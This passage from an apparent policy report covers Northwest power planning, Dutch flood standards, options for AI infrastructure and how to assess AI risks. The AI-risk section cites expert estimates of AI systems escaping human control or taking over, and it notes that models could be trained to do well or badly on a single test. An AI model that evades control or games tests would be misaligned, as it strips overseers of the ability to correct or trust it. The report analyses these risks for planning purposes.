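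TailVaR90 would mean little with so few futures, because the worst tenth of ten is a single future. In return, staff gained a more detailed model, which divides the Northwest into 17 zones and limits how much power can move between them, whereas the 2005 model treated the region as one area. The new model deals with bad outcomes mainly by requiring reserves, one of which uses a measure similar to TailVaR90, an average over the worst 5 percent of errors in forecasting wind and solar output. *Assessing the Risk of Utility Investments in a Least-Cost-Planning Framework*, a Duke University working paper, explains that the choice of futures matters because an investment that is cheapest in one future can be expensive in another.

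Staff then repeated the analysis under 13 sets of assumptions, which they call sensitivities. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Technical Appendix N* gives the details.

| What staff varied | Number | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the supply side | 1 | Most new plants cost 10 to 20 percent more, annual limits on construction fall by about half, no new power lines, new technologies arrive ten years late |
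| Power lines | 3 | Existing lines only; lines planned for about 2031, plus some later ones; further lines from 2033 |
| Cost of new technologies | 2 | 25 percent lower; 50 percent higher |
| Batteries | 1 | Limited supply until 2032 |
| Conservation and other demand-side measures | 1 | Slower progress |
| Federal policy | 1 | Tax credits for clean energy return in 2030 |
| Operation of the dams | 4 | Different rules for spilling water and changing river levels to protect fish |

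All 13 runs produced a mix of conservation, flexible demand, renewables, storage and gas, which is the Council's main evidence that the strategy is robust. But the runs are less varied than they look, because they all draw on the same five demand pathways and none models a future in which the expected data centres do not come. The gas result also partly reflects a 3,000-megawatt cap that staff placed on new gas, which several runs reached. Staff set the cap because the region's pipelines have no guaranteed capacity left for new plants.

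The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Draft Ninth Power Plan* (2026) proposes that by 2032 the region add:

- 1,060 average megawatts of conservation
- 590 megawatts of demand response, mainly by charging electric-car owners less at off-peak times
- 220 megawatts from lowering the voltage on local lines
- 9,000 megawatts of wind and solar
- 5,200 megawatts of storage
- 2,100 megawatts of gas, mostly plants that run at peak times or in dry years

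Wilden (2026), in *Northwest council proposes 11 GW of new generation, 5 GW storage*, reported a fixed cost of $2.3 billion in 2032.

The Council proposed more conservation and demand response, and less gas, than the model run that staff used as a baseline for later tests. That run had 678 average megawatts of conservation, 228 megawatts of demand response and 2,917 megawatts of gas. The Council acknowledged that its model may undervalue demand response.

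Staff next checked whether the strategy would supply enough power in 2031. They simulated 90 years of weather and river conditions for each of the five demand pathways. The Council's standard allows an average of 0.2 shortages a year, with separate limits on their length and size and on shortages in winter and summer. The strategy met the standard easily, averaging 0.068 shortages a year.

The strategy meets the limits on average but fails on the high-growth pathway alone, where the 90 simulated years had 21 shortages against a limit of 18. Eighteen of those shortages came in winter, when the limit is nine. The average gives each of the five pathways equal weight. Based on the published figures, the region would exceed the winter limit if high growth had about a 45 percent chance, and it might exceed the limits on shortage size at a lower chance. The Council knowingly accepted this because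 a strategy that passed on the high-growth pathway would cost more and might leave the region with too much capacity on the others.

Staff repeated the check with the dam operations that a federal court ordered in 2026. The strategy passed overall again, but this time the high-growth pathway passed and two others failed, including one with slower early growth. The only explanation in the appendix is a general one, that limits on the dams change how the system responds to stress. Until staff explain the reversal, the results for individual pathways deserve less confidence than the pooled result.

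They also disclosed two mistakes in the main model, which few private forecasters would have done. The model had used only the lowest forecast of demand from hydrogen production, and it had kept running a coal plant that should have converted to gas. Correcting both mistakes changed the baseline mix only slightly, so staff did not repeat the 13 runs.

In April 2026 Council members asked what the region would build if data centres needed less from it. Staff ran two tests. In one, some new data centres provided their own reserves, and the other left out the two pathways with the most data-centre growth.

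| Resources by 2032 | Baseline | Some data centres provide their own reserves | Without the highest data-centre growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate batteries (MW) | 2,245 | 806 | 0 |
| Solar combined with batteries (MW) | 2,158 | 1,110 | 17 |
| Wind and solar (MW) | 5,314 | 5,202 | 6,780 |
| Gas (MW) | 2,917 | 2,917 | 2,850 |
| Conservation (average MW) | 678 | 555 | 626 |

This may be the most useful result in the draft, because it shows which resources the region needs in any case and which it needs only if the data centres arrive. Without them, the need for gas and conservation barely changes, while the need for new storage almost disappears. Utilities have already planned about 2,000 of the proposed 5,200 megawatts of storage. The rest is a good candidate for options, since batteries are quick to install once a site has its permits and grid connection. The Council instead concluded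 that large data centres may have to provide part of the storage themselves.

The plan was still a draft when the public comment period closed on 16 October 2026 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon and Washington Residents Have Until Friday to Comment on Plan*), so the final version may differ. The Council had held hearings around the region, including one in The Dalles, Oregon, on 29 September (Columbia Gorge News, *Power group to host public hearing on proposed regional energy plan*).

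Disputes over conservation and gas were already visible. The draft would set a limit of $150 per megawatt-hour on the cost of energy savings in Oregon and Washington, but only $70 in Idaho and Montana, because gas and renewables are easier to build in the east. This split drew so much comment during drafting that staff wrote a separate appendix on it, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council asked the public for specific alternatives. On gas, the Sierra Club's campaign *Take Action to Secure a Clean and Reliable Energy Future* urged supporters to oppose new fossil fuel plants and to ask that data centres shift their electricity use when the grid is under strain.

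### A fixed benchmark in Texas, fixed signals in the Netherlands

Texas's water planners use a much simpler rule. Each regional group has to show how its area would cope with a repeat of the drought of record, the period when, according to historical records, natural conditions would have provided the least water. For most of the state, that is the drought of the 1950s. Planners don't have to assign probabilities or run 750 futures, and a city council can understand the standard without a statistician's help.

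The rule is simple, but it does not account for how likely such a drought is or whether full protection is worth the money, and it treats the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. Around the Highland Lakes, which supply Austin, the drought of 2008 to 2015 was worse than that of the 1950s, and planners had to lower their estimate of how much water the lakes could reliably provide. In the earlier example, a region following this kind of rule would prepare for 1,000 megawatts and ignore the 30 percent chance of needing only 400.

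Texas does set some signals in advance. For each water source, a regional plan must identify which conditions to consider when deciding whether to begin a drought response, and what actions to take. Texas uses these signals to manage a shortage once it has started, while Dutch planners also use signals to decide what to build.

In their method, adaptive pathways, planners first ask under what conditions each measure would stop working. The storm surge barrier near Rotterdam closes when forecasters expect very high water. As the sea rises it will have to close more often, and at some point the closures will disrupt the port too much or wear out the machinery. Planners can estimate that point in centimetres of sea-level rise without knowing the year it will arrive. They then map the measures that could follow, note which choices would rule out others, and monitor the sea to know when to start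 the next measure.

The signal has to come early enough to leave time for construction. Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres and its replacement takes 20 years to build. Work must begin at 40 centimetres if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, but at 20 centimetres if it rises by 15 millimetres a year. A careful planner watches the rate as well as the level, and may reserve land for the replacement now, which is an option in the Council's sense.

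The Council's 2005 model had a similar trigger, but it applied only to simulated utilities, which started or cancelled plants according to a rule. Real utilities did not have to follow the rule. Dutch planners put the signals in the plan, so outsiders can see when the government has missed one.

### Options for AI infrastructure

The same approach suits data centres, because the slowest steps, such as environmental reviews, land rights and grid studies, can take years but often cost little compared with the buildings and chips. A public body could pay for these steps early and delay the expensive ones until demand is clearer.

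| Option | What the public pays for now | What it can put off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Environmental review, water rights, outline design | The lease and construction | Local opinion or the rules may change before anyone builds |
| Grid connection | Engineering study, land for the line, deposits on transformers | Building the line and substation | Developers may hold places they never use |
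| Public computing | A fee for the right to rent a set amount at a set price | The rental itself | Suppliers may charge too much or fail to deliver in a shortage |

The government could apply this to the 16 federal sites that the US Department of Energy has identified for data centres, preparing all of them but leasing only as contracts are signed. Developers should pay a fee that rises each year to hold a grid connection, and should lose it after a set date. Without such rules, they could reserve grid capacity speculatively.

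Options on chips should work differently from options on sites, because a permitted site keeps most of its value for years, while a chip bought today will soon be outdated by cheaper and faster ones. A research agency should therefore reserve an amount of computing, measured by performance, and let the supplier choose the hardware. The fee could be high when chips are scarce, but the earlier example suggests that a public buyer can afford a high fee. The region paid 30 units for its options, and its strategy would have cost less on average than building everything at once as long as the fee stayed below 248.

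The example leaves out the cost of waiting. If anything the region builds later arrives a year late, the options strategy would leave the region 400 megawatts short for that year in the middle case and 600 short in the high case, an average shortfall of 0.5 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 320 megawatts. The options save 218 units on average, so they remain cheaper as long as a year's delay costs less than about 0.68 units per megawatt, or about two thirds of the cost of building a megawatt.

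Clifford argues that Britain should build quickly because too little compute is worse than too much. That may be true for an AI company racing its competitors, but delay often does less harm to the public, because a project that cannot connect to the grid in one region may go ahead in another, and only the first region loses the jobs and taxes. The public would lose more if the delay held up a hospital system or a national laboratory. A planner should therefore estimate the harm to companies and to the public separately, and ask companies that want faster construction to pay for it.

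Fast growth limits how long planners can keep their options open. Suppose a region has grid capacity for 2,000 megawatts of data centres, and a new line takes six years. If load grows by 100 megawatts a year, work on the line can wait until load reaches 1,400 megawatts. If it grows by 300 megawatts a year, work must start at 200 megawatts, which is almost immediately. If planners have already secured the land and permits, and construction takes only three years, they can wait until load reaches 1,100 megawatts even at the faster rate. Planners should use metered load and paid deposits, not announcements, to decide when to start.

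A plan also needs criteria for stopping. The utilities' forecasts for 1981–82 fell every year after 1974. A rule to pause new commitments after three reductions in a row would have taken effect in 1977, four years before the Supply System stopped work on plants 4 and 5. Such a rule is easy to find in hindsight, and an overly sensitive one would halt useful projects after every weak year. But a pause costs much less than an abandoned plant, and if the rule had been in the bond documents, investors would have known to watch for repeated reductions.

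## Assessing AI risks that have no long record

A rule for pausing construction works because planners can compare their forecasts with metered load. They have no such measurement for most of the harm AI may do. Risk analysis earned trust in older sectors because analysts had long records, agreed on units and worked to a standard the government had accepted. Flood protection in the Netherlands, where 60 percent of the land could flood, shows how these conditions work together and what planners can do when records are too short.

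### From a yearly chance of death to a dike standard

In 1953 a storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Until then, engineers had raised dikes to match the highest water level on record nearby. The commission that planned the response proposed setting the standard by probability instead. In the west, where a flood would do the most damage, dikes would have to withstand a water level that the sea had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year.

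Since 2017 Dutch law has limited the chance of an actual flood, which depends on the strength of the dike as well as the height of the water. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), a guide by the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, explains how the limits were derived, starting with a political decision that nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The Delta Programme has until 2050 to reach that level everywhere. By comparison, traffic kills about 4 in 100,000 Dutch people a year, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*.

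The individual's risk is the product of three numbers:

chance of death = chance of a flood × share of those present who die × (1 − share who leave in time)

Planners set the left side to 0.00001 and solve for the chance of a flood. Suppose 35 percent of a neighbourhood's residents would leave in time, and a flood would kill 1 percent of those who remained. The chance of a flood can then be at most 0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.65) = 0.0015 a year, or about 1 in 650. Small, deep polders (low-lying land enclosed by dikes) fill quickly, so a flood there may kill 10 percent of those who remain. If only 15 percent could leave in time, the limit would be about 1 in 8,500 a year.

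| Type of area | Share of those present who die | Limit if nobody leaves in time | Limit if 90% leave in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow polder | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Large, deep polder | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Small, deep polder | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

This calculation sets the standard for about a third of the country's 234 dike segments. For most of the others, a cost-benefit analysis justified a stricter limit. Analysts valued each death at €6.7 million and the losses of each person affected at €12,500, which covers ruined keepsakes, lost income and the trouble of evacuating. If a flood would kill 100 people and affect 50,000 others, those losses come to about €1.3 billion, excluding property damage. Cutting the annual chance of that flood from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is worth about €1.2 million a year. At the analysts' discount rate of 5.5 percent and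 economic growth of 1.9 percent, that benefit is worth roughly €32 million today, so a dike reinforcement that costs less is worth building.

Planners also check the chance of a single disaster that kills thousands, because a limit on each person's risk can miss it. TU Delft gives the example of a car whose defects kill 1 in 100,000 owners a year. Someone dies about once a century if 1,000 of the cars are on the road, but 100 people die every year if there are 10 million, although each owner's risk is the same. Planners set stricter standards for six dike segments because a flood there could kill unusually many people.

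Measurements of water levels go back perhaps a hundred years, so engineers must extrapolate a long way to estimate a 1-in-10,000 flood. They therefore treat a flood probability as a degree of belief that changes with new information. For example, once a new dam has held back a full reservoir, they consider a breach much less likely, although the dam has not changed.

AI planners could also express their beliefs as probabilities. But Dutch engineers who disagree can exchange data, ask for second opinions and settle on best practice because they share an understanding of how dikes fail. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about how an AI system might escape human control.

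### What planners can count for each AI hazard

| Hazard | What planners can count | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Power shortages | Shortages per year, their length and size | 0.07 a year on average in the Northwest's draft plan, 0.23 if demand grows fast |
| Cyberattack and other misuse | Reported incidents, models' scores on tests | For a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with very capable AI |
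| Loss of jobs | Employment, hiring, wages | From no fall in total employment to unemployment of 10–20% |
| Loss of human control | No cases, only behaviour in tests | From 0.4% by 2100 (extinction) to about 50% within three years (takeover) |

Of the AI risks, power shortages are the most like floods. Planners disagree mainly about demand, which they will eventually observe. Weather records are less useful for new kinds of failure. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost at once, which left the grid with a sudden surplus. Planners could have found that danger by asking data-centre owners how their equipment was set to respond to a fault, but not by studying ninety years of weather data.

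Misuse is harder to count, because attackers hide and many victims never report a crime. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report's finding that scams, fraud and blackmail involving AI are already happening, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited. The OECD tracks incidents that appear in the media, so its count rises with journalists' interest as well as with actual harm. Tests of models give more precise measurements of what a model could help someone do, but they don't measure how many people will try.

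Planners have only judgement to assess the worst misuse of AI. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and biosecurity specialists to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. The respondents thought that screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on models could bring the risk back to about 0.4 percent. AI risk planners need this kind of estimate because it connects a risk to a measurable capability and to a remedy.

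Governments measure employment every month, but the figures do not show whether hiring fell because of AI, high interest rates or a recession. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report gives a much milder picture, in which total employment may not fall but demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is already declining. Both forecasts could look right for a year or two, so a planner would need to track young workers separately.

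Among AI risks, estimates differ most for the risk of losing control of AI. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the gap hardly narrowed.

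Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, is far more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would make the important decisions and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He put the odds at about 50 percent if development continues as fast as possible. Spread evenly over the three years, that is about 21 percent a year. On a podcast the following week he said the risk over the next year was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

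These figures describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake, but each can be compared with the Dutch flood limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread over the 78 years to 2100, is a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 20,000, or five times the limit. If a takeover killed one person in ten, a 10 percent chance of a takeover in a year would put the risk at a thousand times the limit. The two estimates are far apart, but a government that applied this limit to AI would consider either one unacceptable.

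This does not prove that AI is too dangerous to develop. People tend to overstate very small probabilities, so 0.38 percent may mean little more than "unlikely". Unlike a flood, which has few benefits, AI may also save lives by speeding up medical research, so a planner who wanted to slow it down would have to count the deaths that the delay might cause.

### What existing assessments do

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest regular assessment of AI risks. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, but that the experts had full control of the content. The report covers malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, such as job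 losses. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, it leaves open whether progress will slow, plateau or accelerate by 2030. CADE also relays a warning that tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave in use.

The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the experts make no specific policy recommendations. This probably helps governments with opposing policies endorse the same evidence. But a planner choosing between spending on DNA screening and on grid security would still need estimates of likelihoods and costs.

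The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models itself, often before release, for skills such as hacking and for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also studies whether models evade human control. This is the nearest equivalent to inspecting a dike, but unlike a dike inspector, the institute has no legal right of access and no legal limit to check results against. It depends on developers to let it test their models.

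The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as government delegates, and must produce one summary report a year without prescribing policy. A national planner could draw on the panel and the International AI Safety Report for evidence, and on an institute like the UK's for test results. It would still have to decide for itself what a finding should change in its own country. Methods for some of that work do not exist yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject for research.

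### How well people have forecast AI

An AI risk plan depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and recent forecasts were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

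Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that earlier that summer, top forecasters had given AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one that year.

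Shorter-term forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The exception was a test of hacking skills, probably the most important one for a risk planner to forecast correctly, where models scored 20 percentage points above the forecast.

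Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75 percent. At 75 percent, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months take 16. A planner could use such a scenario as the fast end of a range, with the superforecasters' estimates near the slow end.

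Forecasts of AI's effects have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected no large change in national output or employment by late 2026, and in October he judged that he had been right. Planners should therefore forecast abilities and effects separately. A model's score on a hacking test may double in a year while the number of successful attacks barely changes, or attacks may rise because criminals have started using an older model.

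AI systems can now make some of these forecasts. Alexander reports that they match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, at far lower cost than a team of experts. But a planner mostly needs answers to conditional questions, such as how much the risk of an epidemic would fall if Congress required DNA screening. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Both AI systems and human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

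### What opposing camps would ask of a planner

Christiano's main request is that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks this would take at least some months and possibly a year. Constantin (2026) reports his reasoning in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If a company later had to slow down because its models were becoming dangerous, it would be afraid to stop, because a rival country could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking for himself, and he admitted that few people share his view.

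He also doubts that current risk assessment is good enough to notice when things start to go wrong. He would presumably want a public body to provide measurements inside the companies, security rules, and someone with the power to slow development at short notice. A five-year plan would be of little use to him. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless developers slow down.

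In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that their adaptation will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents. They describe this resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

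A planning body suits their programme well. It could identify which hospitals, courts and power companies are least prepared, estimate the cost of strengthening them and check progress every few years. It could also recommend reforms to institutions that hold back AI's benefits, which a body concerned only with danger would neglect.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI can do research whose answers are hard to check. Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between easily verified tasks, such as many mathematical proofs, and open-ended work. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. If AI agents learn to do good open-ended research, AI could speed up its own development, and Christiano's short timetable would become much more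 plausible. Both sides therefore have reason to want regular, independent tests of how much AI research AI systems can do, and a planning body could pay for them.

Other camps would ask for something else. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees regulation as the main danger, with texts from two research institutes. One institute wants AI halted or strictly limited to prevent human extinction. The other focuses on AI's present harm to marginalised groups and defends the right to refuse a technology. Andreessen would probably want no risk plan at all, while the second institute would want a count of people harmed now. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such accounts treat AI's future as fixed, which narrows the policies that governments consider. They sampled one text per camp, so their study shows the range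 of opinion but not how common each view is.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

Members of an AI council could not use TailVaR90 on these risks, since they would never agree on the probabilities it requires. They could still agree on what to do if a particular event happened. Dutch law, for example, sets two flood probabilities for each dike segment, an alert value and a higher legal maximum. When an inspection finds that the chance of a flood has passed the alert value, the dike's manager must inform the minister and may qualify for a subsidy. The gap between the two values gives engineers time to strengthen the dike.

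Xavier proposes similar "if-then" triggers for AI in government. If models reach a certain ability, or certain incidents occur, stricter access rules, an independent review or a suspension would take effect automatically. A council could write such triggers for the whole country. For instance, if a model could break into a realistic copy of a utility's control system, utilities might have to disconnect their controls from the internet within six months.

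The alert has to come early, because AI scores can rise quickly toward the top of a test's scale. Suppose planners had needed a year to prepare for models that solve 90 percent of FrontierMath, and had set the alert at 50 percent. Models scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by the following September, so the planners would have had less than nine months. Todd suggests tracking how often such scores double, so that a rise from 2 to 4 percent counts as much as one from 10 to 20. An alert at 10 percent might have looked absurdly cautious, but it would have given planners more time. Planners should also use several tests for each danger, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on any single test.

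Some measures are worth taking whichever estimate is right. At the Dutch value of €6.7 million a life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost €670 billion in deaths alone. If a DNA-screening programme prevented a tenth of such epidemics, it would avoid an average of €67 billion in losses for each one expected without it.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected loss per year | Value of preventing a tenth of it |
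|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | €2 billion | €200 million |
| 1.5% | €10 billion | €1 billion |

A programme that costs €150 million a year is worthwhile at either estimate, so members who disagree fivefold about the risk can both vote for it. One that costs €500 million a year is worthwhile only at the higher estimate. The council could design it in advance and start it only if AI reaches the ability the specialists were asked to assume, which would make it an option in the Northwest Council's sense. Offline backups for hospitals and utilities are probably worthwhile at either estimate, since they also help against ordinary criminals and equipment failures.

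Where members still disagree, they should publish their separate estimates. The OECD's scenarios for AI in 2030 range from a plateau to faster progress, and Xavier notes that the OECD gives none of them a probability. That is honest, but legislators cannot tell which scenario to budget for. A council could list each member's probability with the reasons for it, any financial interest, and the evidence that would change that member's mind. It could also ask all members to forecast the same events over the next twelve months and publish their scores in the following report. Over several years, readers would learn whose judgement to trust on short-term questions, although a good record on those does not guarantee a good forecast of an AI takeover.

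### What a public plan cannot say

The Dutch government reports the condition of its main flood defences to parliament, including the ones that fall short, and this does not make a storm more likely to hit the weakest dike. But a hacker might well use a published list of badly protected power stations, and if planners reported that a certain model gives good advice on making a pathogen, the wrong people would know which model to steal. Planners also have to keep some test questions secret, because developers train models on public text and a model could learn the answers.

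AI companies protect their secrets poorly. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. A public body that collected every developer's training methods in one place would be an even more attractive target, so it should collect as little as possible. Inspectors could examine sensitive records on a company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

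US freedom-of-information law already lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets, so an AI council could publish its plan with a secret annex. The public part could still state which thresholds AI models had crossed and when, what action the plan required, and who had to take it. Council members with security clearance and the relevant committees of Congress would see the evidence. At least one cleared member should come from outside the security agencies and have the right to publish a dissent that reveals no secrets.

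Most secrets should also expire. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before describing it publicly, and the council could likewise publish a weakness in the grid once utilities had repaired it. Knowledge of how to make a weapon might have to stay secret indefinitely.

Secrecy would make it easier to hide bad news. Bonneville held back its conservation study in 1976 until the utilities had signed their contracts, even though it had no national-security reason to do so. An AI company could ask the council to classify a test result that was merely embarrassing, and an agency that wanted more data centres could classify a forecast of power shortages. To discourage this, Congress could have an independent auditor review the annex every year, publish the number of items withheld on each legal ground and order the release of any that did not qualify.

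## Getting others to follow the plan

Even after an AI council had settled its forecasts, options and triggers, it would not own any power stations, chips or models. Other organisations would have to act on its plan, and some of them would not want to. Legislators have tied plans to action in five main ways, which the table ranks by how serious the consequences of ignoring the plan are.

| Mechanism | Example | Whom it binds | Cost of ignoring the plan |
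|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency requirement: an agency's decisions must by law agree with the adopted plan | Northwest Council | Bonneville | A large purchase needs its own Act of Congress |
| Funding conditions | MPOs, Texas water groups | Anyone who wants the money | No federal grant or state loan |
| Surcharge | Northwest Council | Utilities that buy from Bonneville | 10 to 50 percent on top of Bonneville's rates, if Bonneville agrees |
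| Duty to respond | UK Climate Change Committee | Ministers | A public explanation |
| Influence by example | Northwest Council | Nobody | None in law |

### The consistency requirement

Once the Northwest Council adopts a plan, Bonneville's purchases of power and savings must be consistent with it. But under section 6 of the 1980 Act, which the Northwest Power and Conservation Council reproduces on its website, Bonneville's own administrator generally judges whether they are. Congress added an outside check for what it called major resources. The U.S. Congress defined these as resources of more than 50 average megawatts that Bonneville acquires for more than five years. One large data centre can use that much power. The check has five steps:

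1. Bonneville publishes a notice of the proposed purchase and sends it to the Council, its customers and the governors of the states where the plant would stand.
2. At least 60 days later, a hearing officer holds public hearings and may allow cross-examination.
3. Bonneville publishes a written decision on whether the purchase is consistent with the plan.
4. The Council has 60 days to make its own finding, which needs five of its eight members.
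5. Bonneville sends the record to Congress and waits at least 90 days before going ahead.

If either Bonneville or the Council finds the purchase inconsistent with the plan, Bonneville can go ahead only if it finds that it needs the resource to meet its obligations and Congress passes a law specifically authorising the spending. If the Council makes no finding, Bonneville's finding stands.

Congress also gave the Council a reason to finish its first plan on time. Until a plan existed, the Council could review purchases against the Act's general priorities, such as conservation before power plants, but this authority expired two years after the Council's creation.

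The check is much weaker below the threshold. A purchase of 500 average megawatts for exactly five years is not a major resource, and neither is one of 49 average megawatts for 30 years. Bonneville may make such purchases even if they conflict with the plan, as long as it decides that they fit the Act's priorities. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council (2007) noted that the Act gives it no particular role in reviewing these purchases, although Bonneville had said it wanted to cooperate. Opponents can still challenge both the adoption of a plan and Bonneville's acquisitions in court under the Act.

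The Council has hardly ever used its power over major resources. Bonneville's 1993 rules, attached to Shurts and Kujala's *Deferral of Review of Section 6(c) Policy* (2017), record one review in the previous five-year period. Another review covered a power project in Washington state. Bonneville found the purchase consistent with the plan, and the Council agreed in July 1993 (Bonneville Power Administration, *Proposed Tenaska Washington II Generation Project*). Shurts and Kujala reported no reviews after the rules changed that year. In 1998, 2005 and 2012, Bonneville and the Council agreed to put off even updating the rules.

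Morlan (2005), in *Review of Council's 6c Policy*, explained why the Northwest Power and Conservation Council had few Bonneville purchases to review. Congress had expected Bonneville to buy most of the region's new power, but utilities increasingly acquired their own. The Council had also advised Bonneville not to acquire power plants, so the more closely Bonneville followed the plan, the less the Council had to review. In the draft of its fourth plan, the Council called the review its most important authority over Bonneville's purchases, and said that "even this authority is indirect."

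The requirement has mattered more for conservation, which Bonneville has to acquire whether or not it buys power. Grist, Eckman and colleagues (2015) reported in *Model Conservation Standards for the Seventh Power Plan* that the region had exceeded the Council's conservation targets every year since 2005. They worked for the Council, which set the targets and collected the figures, so this is not independent evidence. Still, planners have far more chances to influence an agency through a duty that applies every year than through a veto over rare purchases.

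The veto may soon matter again, because Bonneville's new contracts with its customers start in October 2028 and could require it to buy large amounts of power for the first time in decades. Bonneville Power Administration's *Commercial Acquisition Process and Planning* (2026) allows about eight months to choose a supplier, then one to three and a half years for reviews and the contract. It estimates that a consistency review would take about four and a half months if expedited and more than a year otherwise.

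A year of hearings may add little delay for a new plant, because a full environmental study can take more than two years anyway. For an existing plant, the environmental step takes about a month, so the hearings would be the main obstacle. Bonneville is considering simpler hearings, or regular ones every two years. In its draft Ninth Plan, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council urged Bonneville to have the process ready before it is needed.

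A federal agency buying computing time would face a worse version of this problem, because the chips would lose value during the hearings. An AI council could approve categories of purchases when it adopted its plan, such as rentals below a set price per unit of performance, and hold hearings only on other purchases. The council should add up an agency's purchases when it applies its threshold for review, so that the agency could not avoid review by splitting a contract.

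### Money tied to the plan

MPOs cannot veto a federal decision, but federal money for roads and public transit in their areas depends on documents they write. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, an MPO writes a long-range plan and a shorter-term programme that lists projects for at least the next four years. Most projects seeking federal transport money must be in the programme, and every project in it must be consistent with the plan. The governor must also approve the programme.

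Federal rules have also required fiscal constraint since 1991, so planners may list only projects the region can expect to pay for. The federal guidance in *Clarifying Fiscal Constraint Guidance* (2017) lets planners count money from a new toll if there is clear evidence that the governor, the legislature or other decision-makers support it. If a state has regularly raised its fuel tax, planners may assume that the increases will continue at the same rate.

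If a region can reasonably expect $3 billion but wants projects costing $5 billion, its planners have to choose which projects to include. They may put the rest on an "illustrative" list, but nobody has to build them, even if more money becomes available.

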